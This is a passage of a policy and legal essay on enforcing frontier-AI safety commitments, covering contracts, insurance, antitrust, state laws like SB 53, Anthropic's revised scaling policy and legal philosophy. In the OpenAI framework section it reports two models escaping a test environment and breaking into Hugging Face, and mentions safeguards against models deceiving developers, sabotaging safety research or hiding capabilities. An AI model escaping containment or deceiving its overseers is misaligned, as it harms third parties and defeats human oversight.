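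Critics doubt that the nonprofit's control is real. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* quotes experts and advocates who see numerous ways for the for-profit company to end up in charge. The nonprofit's power to appoint directors matters more than its stake in the company, which was only about 26% after the restructuring. A better reason for doubt than the small stake is that the two boards had largely the same members at the time, so a nonprofit board that wanted to punish the company's directors would mostly have had to punish its own members.

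An attorney general, or a successor with other priorities, can agree to relax the commitments. But both states elect their attorneys general, so voters can hold them responsible. A resident who thought OpenAI had broken a commitment would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act, because courts rarely let members of the public enforce such agreements themselves.

### Microsoft and the definition of AGI

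OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early investor, once excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its nonprofit board would decide when the company had built it. The term looked like a public safeguard because, in principle, the board could keep the most powerful technology from a commercial investor.

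Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract in October 2025 to require a panel of independent experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

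Both parties had good commercial reasons to monitor how this clause was applied. OpenAI would benefit from an early finding of AGI because Microsoft would lose rights, and Microsoft would benefit from a late one. Each could be relied on to challenge the other's evidence. But they would be arguing about who owned the technology, and neither would gain anything under this clause by showing that the technology was dangerous.

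The panel is still useful. Nobody can define AGI precisely enough to prevent every dispute, so the companies agreed on who would settle one. A contract could have a similar panel decide whether a model has passed a dangerous capability threshold, and forbid the model's release until the panel has decided. The October deal also shows the risk of relying on such terms, because two companies, without giving the public a vote, replaced a safeguard that OpenAI had presented as part of its mission to benefit humanity.

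### Evaluators

Evaluators need access to developers' models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after public release.

If a developer withholds a promised model, the evaluator notices immediately, as the UK's institute did after the Bletchley summit, but it has few remedies. It loses no money, so damages would be close to zero, and terminating the agreement would end the access it wanted. A court order to provide the model would help, but it requires a binding agreement, and memoranda of understanding with the British government are not normally binding. American testers have had more influence since the export controls of June 2026, but that influence comes from the state's other powers, and the access agreement adds little.

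In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could notice things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as a team skipping a safety check to meet a deadline. Their contracts determine what they could do about it. If they may only advise, management can ignore them without the public knowing. If they may publish, the company will want a right to review their reports and remove trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, and it could easily use that right to suppress a report.

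Outside testers have already faced this issue. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. METR published its findings, but readers could not tell what it would have written without that condition.

A better contract would let the company delete only listed kinds of information, within a fixed number of days, and let the evaluator state publicly that the company had done so. It would also require public notice if the company dismissed the evaluator early. Otherwise, an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to accept weaker terms at each renewal.

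### Cloud providers and insurers

Frontier developers need enormous computing power to train and serve their models, so a cloud provider could harm one faster than most regulators could by cutting off its service. In January 2021, Amazon gave the social network Parler one day's notice before suspending its cloud service for failing to remove violent content. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. A cloud provider could similarly make its service to AI developers conditional on safeguards, such as an independent test before each release.

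Providers have trouble detecting breaches because they normally promise not to look at what customers do on the provider's machines. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its contract allowed this, but it acted only after The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had checked its own business records and not the customer's data.

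Money is the greater obstacle. If Microsoft suspended OpenAI, it would risk losing a large part of that $250 billion order and would damage its own investment. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and have invested in it. A developer that lost one provider could also move to another with looser terms, although moving a large operation takes time. A cloud provider is most likely to enforce a safety clause when a scandal threatens its reputation or when the law would hold it responsible too.

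Insurers have a more direct interest, because they pay when something goes wrong. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has combined insurance with inspection since 1866, and its inspections gave factory owners a financial reason to repair dangerous boilers. An AI insurer could likewise inspect a developer's safeguards, charge more if they were weak and refuse cover if the developer denied it access.

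Insurers learned which boilers were dangerous because boilers exploded often, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and many insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance forms, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. An insurer that does offer cover pays for losses only up to the policy limit, so one that covers $500 million has no further financial reason to prevent a $500 million disaster from becoming a $50 billion one.

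If a developer breaks a safety condition in its insurance policy and the insurer refuses to pay, victims may have less money to claim against. Compulsory motor insurance laws often make the insurer pay the injured person anyway and let it recover the money from the driver. A compulsory scheme for AI would need a similar rule.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Competitors would be unusually keen enforcers. If three developers agreed not to train a model above a certain capability until they had better safeguards, each would watch the other two closely, because a developer that broke the agreement could take its customers. But all three could also agree to abandon the limit, and the original agreement might be illegal from the start.

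Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety in that market, and said that arguments for an exception should be made to Congress. Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making an argument very similar to the association's.

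European law also protects competition over technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The carmakers could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete on it. A pact on AI would have a different purpose, because it would hold back dangerous capabilities rather than a cleaner product. EU law allows some agreements whose benefits outweigh the restriction, if consumers get a fair share. But the AI companies would have to prove that their pact met these conditions, and nobody can measure the benefits they would rely on.

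The legal risk is highest for a joint promise to delay products, and much lower for work on shared testing methods or warnings about security flaws. Each company may also pause on its own. American companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but a favourable reply does not stop private lawsuits. A court would not enforce a pact it found unlawful, so a company that had waited could recover nothing from one that cheated. Amodei's fifth principle avoids most of this difficulty, because the government would set the pace by law and companies would not have to agree on it themselves.

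### Making a safety term harder to drop

The hospital in the earlier example might quietly give up its 72-hour clause in return for a discount, or overlook late reports for so long that the developer can argue the hospital has waived its right to prompt ones. A customer that profits from a model may prefer fewer safeguards, because refusals and delays cost it money.

The parties to a contract can give an outsider the right to enforce a term by naming it as a third-party beneficiary. Under the usual American rule, they can still change the term until the beneficiary sues to enforce it, relies on it or accepts it at their request. They can give up that power by requiring the beneficiary's consent to any change in the contract itself. English law has similar rules under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, but many commercial contracts exclude the act.

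No developer would sign a contract that let any member of the public claim damages, for the reason the New York court gave in the case of the burned warehouse. A developer might accept a contract that gave one named organisation narrower rights, such as seeing incident reports and asking a court to order compliance. Conservation easements already work this way. A landowner promises a land trust not to build on a property, and most American states allow the agreement to give another charity the power to enforce that promise, even if the charity has no financial stake in the land. An AI safety organisation could hold an equivalent right, but it would also need access to information to learn of breaches.

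A developer can also pay a deposit to an independent agent and lose it if, for example, an agreed panel finds that it released a model without the promised tests. This avoids the difficulty of proving a loss, and the money is available even if the developer later runs out of cash. But American courts refuse to enforce contractual penalties, so the amount must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. A hospital that stood to lose $400,000 could probably not keep a $50 million deposit. English courts have been more flexible since 2015, when the UK Supreme Court allowed sums that protect a legitimate interest and are not out of all proportion to it.

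A legislature can avoid the rule on penalties by requiring the deposit by statute. Since 1977 American law has made surface coal-mine operators post a bond before they receive a permit. The regulator releases the money as the operator restores the land, and can use it to pay for the restoration if the operator does not do it. Officials can estimate the cost of restoration in advance, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. A bond for frontier developers would therefore work better if the developer forfeited it for a definite act, such as refusing an inspector access or releasing a model before the tests were complete.

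## When does a developer's published safety promise become enforceable?

Developers were publishing safety frameworks years before any law required them to. A company that ignored its own framework broke no contract, because it had not made the promise to any particular party. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets the state seek a fine when a large frontier developer breaks its own framework, though the developer still decides most of what the framework says.

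### The duty to follow one's own framework

Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The act sets no minimum strength for any safeguard.

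A company violates the act if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" or makes a "materially false or misleading statement" about whether it is following the framework, the catastrophic risk from its models, or how it manages that risk. The act excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework. A company that fails to follow its framework because it honestly misread it has therefore still broken the law, although the fine depends on the severity of the violation.

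New York's RAISE Act copies nearly all of this. In the New York State Senate's text, however, the framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California asks only how it "approaches" them. The difference could matter, because the easiest way to avoid breaking a framework is to write a vague one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, counts the level of detail among the choices California makes as it puts the law into practice. (Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives incident reports.)

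In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for the fine, which in California is at most $1 million per violation. Employees in California whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can't sue over the framework itself, but they can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting violations to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This protection could make insiders more willing to report breaches. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

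SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract required a company to drop one of the safeguards in its framework, the company could argue that SB 53 did not apply to that part of its work.

### Audits in Illinois from 2028

Illinois has tried to solve the detection problem by requiring an annual audit. The governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for both the framework duty and the audits, but The Paypers reported that the audits start a year earlier. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after 1 January 2028 has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

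The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act, and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The company can require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so an attorney general would need to use other investigative powers to obtain the missing passages.

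Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that the processes work. This is right about compliance, but the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own framework and has no mandate to judge whether that framework is strict enough. A company that promises only one afternoon of testing passes if it does that much. The private inspectors under the FRONTIER Act would have the harder job of deciding whether the safeguards are adequate.

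An Illinois audit could still be useful in California and New York. The three states' laws share a template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, so a company will probably write one framework for all three. If an auditor finds that the company departed from the framework, the other two states' attorneys general will have evidence they could not easily have collected themselves.

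### How a company can rewrite its framework

All three laws let the company change its framework, whether to strengthen or weaken it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official approves the change or decides whether the justification is good enough, so the company could drop a test on the grounds that its competitors do not do it.

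The 30 days a company has to publish a changed framework cause a further problem. Suppose a framework forbids releasing a certain kind of model until an outside team has tested the safeguards. On 1 March the company deletes this rule, on 2 March it releases an untested model, and on 30 March it publishes the new framework with a paragraph of reasons. The law's wording supports two readings. The company would argue that it complied with the framework in force on 2 March and had until the end of the month to publish it. An attorney general could reply that a company must follow the framework it has published, so the old rule still applied.

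The company would also have to be careful about what it said in the meantime. Its transparency report, due no later than the release, must summarise the steps it took to meet its framework, and would be misleading if it implied that the old framework still applied.

Even on the company's reading, a rewrite should apply only to future conduct. A company that skipped a test in March could hardly cure the breach by deleting the requirement in April. It has to change the rule before it acts and then explain the change publicly. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, is right that companies can no longer let these commitments be "abandoned quietly", but they can still abandon them openly.

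### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic did this in February 2026 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to PC Gamer, the company promised in the first version, from September 2023, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the pledge as covering both development and deployment.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and then only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The second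 is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Anthropic decides whether either situation exists.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. More powerful models appear before longer laboratory studies finish. One company alone might also be unable to build some safeguards for future models. Finally, Anthropic argues that if the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

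The last argument may well be correct, but it applies to almost any pause that would put a company at a disadvantage. A pledge to stop matters most when competitors keep going, and that is when Anthropic now says it might not stop. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so revising it broke none of the company's own rules. But people who had understood the pledge as a fixed limit were mistaken about what the company had promised.

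The new version is stricter in other ways. Anthropic will publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and submit some of them to outside reviewers. The board must approve any change to the policy and must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish each revision by the day it takes effect, whereas SB 53 would allow 30 days. By 8 July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

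SB 53 probably had no bearing on the change in February. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the act, and calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "our voluntary safety policy". Other companies could copy this arrangement, keeping their boldest promises in a document the state cannot enforce and limiting the enforceable one to things they are certain to do.

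An attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also fits the act's broad definition of a framework. But the act requires only "a" framework, and Anthropic has published a separate one. The ban on misleading statements is wider, because it covers anything a company says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic can drop a voluntary pledge, but the ban prevents it from claiming that it still keeps the pledge.

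### Proposals for minimum standards

A legislature could limit the damage from developers rewriting their safety frameworks by setting standards that no framework may fall below. Anthropic wants a federal transparency law to contain "a minimum set of standards" that are flexible and do not lock in particular technical methods. Its scaling policy goes further and recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate. If a developer needed a favourable decision before releasing a system, that decision would amount to a licence.

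Minimum standards are hard to set by law because tests go out of date quickly. A law passed in 2024 might have required every developer to run a biology test that today's models pass easily. An agency could update the standards faster than a legislature. New York's DIGIT has a general power to make rules, and the act mentions extra reporting and publication requirements as examples of what it may consider. DIGIT could probably define what "in detail" means, but it is less clear that it could require a particular safeguard.

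Another option is to regulate how companies change their promises instead of what they promise. A company might have to give notice 30 days before a revision takes effect, rather than publish it up to 30 days afterwards. Staff, customers and officials would then have time to object before a release. Such a rule should not delay improvements, but it is hard to sort revisions into stronger and weaker ones. Anthropic's February version, for example, removed a pause but added outside review. However the rule is drafted, making promises harder to withdraw will also lead companies to promise less.

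### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, ranks dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds in all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations.

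The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed within days that OpenAI had violated SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

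OpenAI denied this. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. According to the company, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card had tried to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

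The factual part of this answer is weaker than it appears. OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own staff. In the same release, it assumed that the model had the cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because its tests had not demonstrated it. The Midas Project added that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

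A court would find it hard to settle the dispute over wording. In contract cases, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which would count against OpenAI. When a law imposes a penalty, they often give the defendant the benefit of the doubt. If courts took the second approach to SB 53, companies would have a reason to write ambiguous frameworks. If the clarification changed what the framework required, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification, and a passage in one model's system card is arguably neither.

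California's Attorney General has not said who was right. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether it accepted OpenAI's answer or never examined the question. The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the companies write the standards that others use to grade them. In this case, OpenAI also supplied the interpretation and the test results.

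The question came up again in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so a lack of long-range autonomy could no longer explain missing safeguards. Several experts told Nolan that the models might even have reached the Critical level, at which the framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer her specific questions about this but promised a technical report.

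Even then, the wording was open to dispute. The Critical threshold refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, accepted that the flaws the models had exploited might not meet it. Nolan's July article also calls the framework a voluntary commitment, while her February article describes OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California. The February description is correct if OpenAI uses the Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53.

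### Misleading customers

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave existing legal remedies in place, and parties other than an attorney general can use some of them. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive commercial practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce that ban, and it must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and important enough to affect their choices. In 2014 it used the act against Snapchat, which had told users their messages would disappear, although recipients had several simple ways to save them.

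A claim such as "we tested this model for cyberattack skills before release" is easier to challenge under this law than a promise to pause in future, because the claim was either true or false when the company made it. The promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it or kept advertising it after abandoning it, but a sincere change of mind is not deceptive. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Someone who bought a chatbot to draft emails has probably never opened the company's safety framework, whereas a hospital may have asked for it before signing a contract.

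California's Unfair Competition Law might let a customer enforce SB 53 indirectly. It allows private plaintiffs to sue over "unlawful" business practices, including practices that violate another statute. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim based on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under that law itself. A developer would answer that SB 53 gives enforcement to the Attorney General alone. The customer could reply that the word "only" in the act concerns who may recover the fine. To sue, the customer must have lost money or property through the violation, and a successful claim can bring repayment or a court order, but not damages.

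### Misleading investors

When a developer sells shares to the public, its safety claims can fall under securities law. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the newly registered shares can sue the company over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. For later statements, investors must usually show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Federal law partly protects forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

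Courts treat statements of fact differently from statements of aspiration. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had publicly promoted the company's ethics code and then violated it, because the court regarded the code as aspirational. By contrast, investors sued Massey Energy over what it had told them about safety after a 2010 explosion in one of its mines killed 29 workers. A judge refused to dismiss the case, and it settled for $265 million.

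A safety framework contains both aspirational and actionable statements. SB 53 may make more of them actionable, since a company can't easily call a document aspirational when the law requires the company to comply with it. But investors sue over lost share value, and skipping a test to release a model early may raise a company's share price. They normally sue after an accident or scandal.

### Relying on a promise

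American courts sometimes enforce a promise that was not part of a contract, if someone reasonably relied on it and leaving them with the loss would be unjust. Dan Cohen, a political consultant, gave information to two Minnesota newspapers that had promised not to name him. They named him, and he lost his job. In 1992 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld his $200,000 award.

Cohen had received a promise personally and acted on it. A researcher who turned down another job because Anthropic had pledged to pause could try a similar argument. She would have to explain why she relied on a policy the company had reserved the right to change, and prove a loss. Most people a frontier model might injure would fail earlier, because they have never read the promise or acted on it.

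### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce an older and more general promise. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the public benefit, and gave it roughly $38 million. In 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI had accepted his money for a charitable purpose and then turned itself into a business that enriched its leaders and Microsoft. OpenAI replied that his gifts came with no such conditions, that he had supported creating a for-profit company, and that he was now trying to harm a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

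The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

The deadline for suing matters in these cases because organisations usually move away from a purpose in stages. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, then took billions from Microsoft, and completed its restructuring in 2025. A donor who sues after the first stage may be able to show little harm, but one who waits for clear proof may miss the deadline. State attorneys general are better placed because they can negotiate with a charity before it acts, as California and Delaware did over the restructuring.

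### The European code and the White House accord

Companies can also sign a shared text instead of writing their own. The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Both are voluntary, but only the European text is backed by a statute.

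The code details how providers can meet the duties that the EU's AI Act attaches to models with systemic risk. A company that signs the code and follows it can use this to show that it complies with the act. Companies that do not sign, or that later withdraw, are still bound by the act and must show compliance in some other way. Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but a signatory that does so loses its simplest defence, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that violate the act.

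The code is also stricter than the American state laws about companies rewriting their safety frameworks. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their unredacted framework and send any update within five business days of adopting it. They commit to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable under criteria they set beforehand. This is a modest minimum standard because the companies choose the criteria, but officials can read the whole framework and ask about it.

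OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused in July 2025, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. One Illinois bill, separate from SB 315, would give the European rules some effect in America. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could meet one of the bill's duties by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the part of the EU act that provides for codes of practice.

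The White House accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A signatory that dismissed its auditor would break the accord, but that breach would not violate any statute or require the company to compensate anyone. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but that person would have no power under it to fine or sue. The administration could still punish a company by other means, as it did with Anthropic in June.

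Signing may create legal risk in one indirect way. If a company told customers that an independent auditor was checking its safety controls when there was no auditor, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. California's Attorney General could also sue if the claim concerned catastrophic risk. In either case the company would be liable for lying about the auditor, and it could avoid liability by truthfully saying it had none.

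## What makes an institution's rules binding without moral authority?

The White House accord relies on its signatories' sense of honour, and its overseer cannot punish them. New York can fine a developer for not registering, even if the developer thinks registration is pointless. But the power to punish is only part of what makes a rule binding, because threats and obligations can exist separately. OpenAI gave way in June 2026 to a request that no known legal order backed. New York's smaller developers have a duty to report, but the RAISE Act attaches no fine to it.

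### Austin: a duty is exposure to harm

The English legal philosopher John Austin, in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), defined law as a kind of command. A person commands others by expressing a wish that they do or refrain from something, while being able and willing to harm them if they do not comply. Austin calls this harm a sanction and holds that anyone exposed to it is under a duty. A law covers a class of acts, and law in the strict sense comes from political superiors. The definition does not require that those superiors deserve obedience.

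Even a tiny sanction can make a rule binding. Austin finds a duty wherever there is "the smallest chance of incurring the smallest evil", although he accepts that such a duty is weak. New York's fine of $1,000 a day therefore creates a duty, even for a company with billions in revenue. A reward never does, because offering one is persuasion rather than command. In Austin's terms, the legal defence that California's SB 813 originally offered to certified developers would have encouraged companies to seek certification without obliging them to.

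A politely worded request can still be a command. Austin's example is a petition from soldiers to a Roman commander, which Tacitus described as a prayer that nobody could refuse. If White House officials would have punished OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.6 in June, their request was a command, even though one official later said that no permission was required. Nobody outside the administration knows whether they would have punished the company.

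The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin* observes that Austin's theory has met pervasive criticism but still attracts supporters because it is simple. The theory has difficulty with New York's law. Unless some other law threatens the state's smaller developers with harm, Austin would have to conclude that they have no duty to report incidents. Yet if one of them failed to report an incident, an official at DIGIT who learned of it would correctly say that the developer had broken the law.

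### Hart: being obliged and having an obligation

H. L. A. Hart, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, published the best-known reply to Austin in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Laws, Commands, and Orders*, a gunman tells a bank clerk to hand over the money or be shot, which Austin would call a command. Hart's later chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* explains that such a command creates no obligation. People would say that the clerk was obliged to hand over the money, but not that he had an obligation to do so.

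A person is obliged to do something when he does it because he believes he will otherwise suffer harm. The harm must be serious compared with the burden of complying, and reasonable to expect. A threat to pinch someone does not oblige him to give up his wallet. Having an obligation, by contrast, does not depend on what a person believes, fears or goes on to do. A man called up for military service has an obligation to report even if he has bribed the police and knows he will never be caught.

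The distinction between being obliged and having an obligation applies to the events of June 2026. If OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for fear of ending up like Anthropic, it may have been obliged to wait, but it had no known legal obligation to do so. Anthropic had received a letter issued under a statute, and had an obligation to comply if the statute authorised the letter. If the Commerce Department exceeded its powers, as Legion LegalTech claims in its lawsuit, Anthropic was merely obliged to comply, though its managers had the same reason to switch Fable off either way.

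Hart argues that an obligation is more than a prediction that disobedience will probably bring punishment, which is how a defender of Austin could define it. If it were only a prediction, it would be a contradiction to say that someone had an obligation but no chance of being caught, and people say this without contradicting themselves. The prediction also leaves out how officials use rules. When New York's Attorney General sues over a late report, she argues that the company broke a rule and that this justifies the fine, not that a fine was likely.

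Hart accepts that there would be little point in talking about people's obligations if officials did not usually punish breaches. That condition applies to the system as a whole, so a particular duty can exist without its own sanction. New York's smaller developers therefore have an obligation to report incidents, though it is unenforceable if no other law sets a consequence for failing to report.

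Hart also argues that an observer who records only behaviour misses how people use rules. Such an observer might notice that traffic on a busy street usually stops when a light turns red, and could predict the traffic well by treating the light as a sign that cars will stop, just as clouds are a sign of rain. But drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who does not. Hart calls this the internal point of view. A driver who stops only to avoid a fine takes the external point of view.

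### Rules about rules

Hart next imagines a community with rules about conduct, which he calls primary rules, but no legislature, courts or officials. Nobody could settle disagreements about what the rules were, deliberately change a rule or release someone from a duty. Disputes over whether someone had broken a rule could go on forever.

Legal systems solve these problems with secondary rules, which are rules about other rules. A rule of recognition sets the test for what counts as law, such as enactment by a legislature. Rules of change let people make, amend and repeal rules. Rules of adjudication determine who may decide whether someone has broken a rule, and by what procedure.

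DIGIT's staff can recognise the duty to file a disclosure statement as law because the state legislature enacted it, even if they all consider registration a waste of time. A company that refuses to file breaks a legal obligation, but whether it also does something morally wrong is a separate question. Pomona College's *Hart's positivism* draws this distinction for legal obligations in general. Institutions can bind people without moral authority mainly because officials can identify and apply a rule by its origin, without first agreeing that it is good.

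Voluntary safety frameworks consist almost entirely of primary rules, which set out the company's duties. When The Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework, the two sides disagreed about what the framework required. Before SB 53, no court or agency would have had a clear power to settle that disagreement. The frameworks do have a rule of change, but it lets the company rewrite its own duties.

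Hart considers the lack of anyone to decide disputes a much more serious defect than the lack of official punishment. Ancient Rome had an elaborate system of civil litigation long before the state enforced the judgments. If the loser did not pay, the winner had to seize him or his property. A panel that could authoritatively declare that a developer had broken its framework might therefore be useful even if it could not fine anyone, as long as others acted on its findings.

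Secondary rules also explain contracts, which fit badly into a theory of law as threats. The rules for making a contract give people the power to create legal duties. People who don't follow these rules commit no offence, but they fail to create the duty they wanted. Hart, following the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, compares making a contract to legislating on a small scale. When a hospital and a developer sign a clause on 72-hour reporting, they make a rule for themselves that courts will recognise.

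### A rule can apply without giving a reason

A company can accept that a rule is valid law and still ask why it should comply. Philippa Foot's *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972) explains how this is possible. Some advice depends on what a person wants, so someone who tells a traveller to take a certain train has to withdraw the advice if she learns that he is going elsewhere. But a rule of etiquette, such as the one that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the same way, applies even to someone who thinks it is nonsense.

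In another of Foot's examples, a club secretary tells a member that he should not bring ladies into the smoking room. The secretary does not take this back when told that the member is resigning tomorrow and does not care about his reputation in the club. The rule still applies to him, but he may have no reason to follow it.

Foot argues, controversially, that morality is in the same position. Someone who rejects it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational either, because irrational people defeat their own purposes and he may not. In her view, good people help others because they care about suffering, not because they recognise a duty to care. She later changed her mind. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve reports that in *Natural Goodness* she treated acting on moral reasons as part of practical rationality.

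Institutions can set rules without first settling whether any rule gives everyone a reason to act regardless of their aims, because few people would claim that a filing deadline does. New York's duty to register applies to a large developer that sees no value in registering, just as a club's smoking-room rule applies to a member who is about to leave. To give the developer a reason to comply, the rule's designers have to connect it to something the company already wants, such as money, customers or permission to keep operating.

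### What a status adds

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the American philosopher John Searle distinguished rules that regulate an existing activity, such as speed limits for driving, from rules that create the activity they regulate, such as the rules of chess. Searle gives rules of the second kind the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper from the right printer counts as money, and a document from the right office counts as a licence. The paper has this status because people accept that it does, not because of its physical properties, and the status brings powers and duties.

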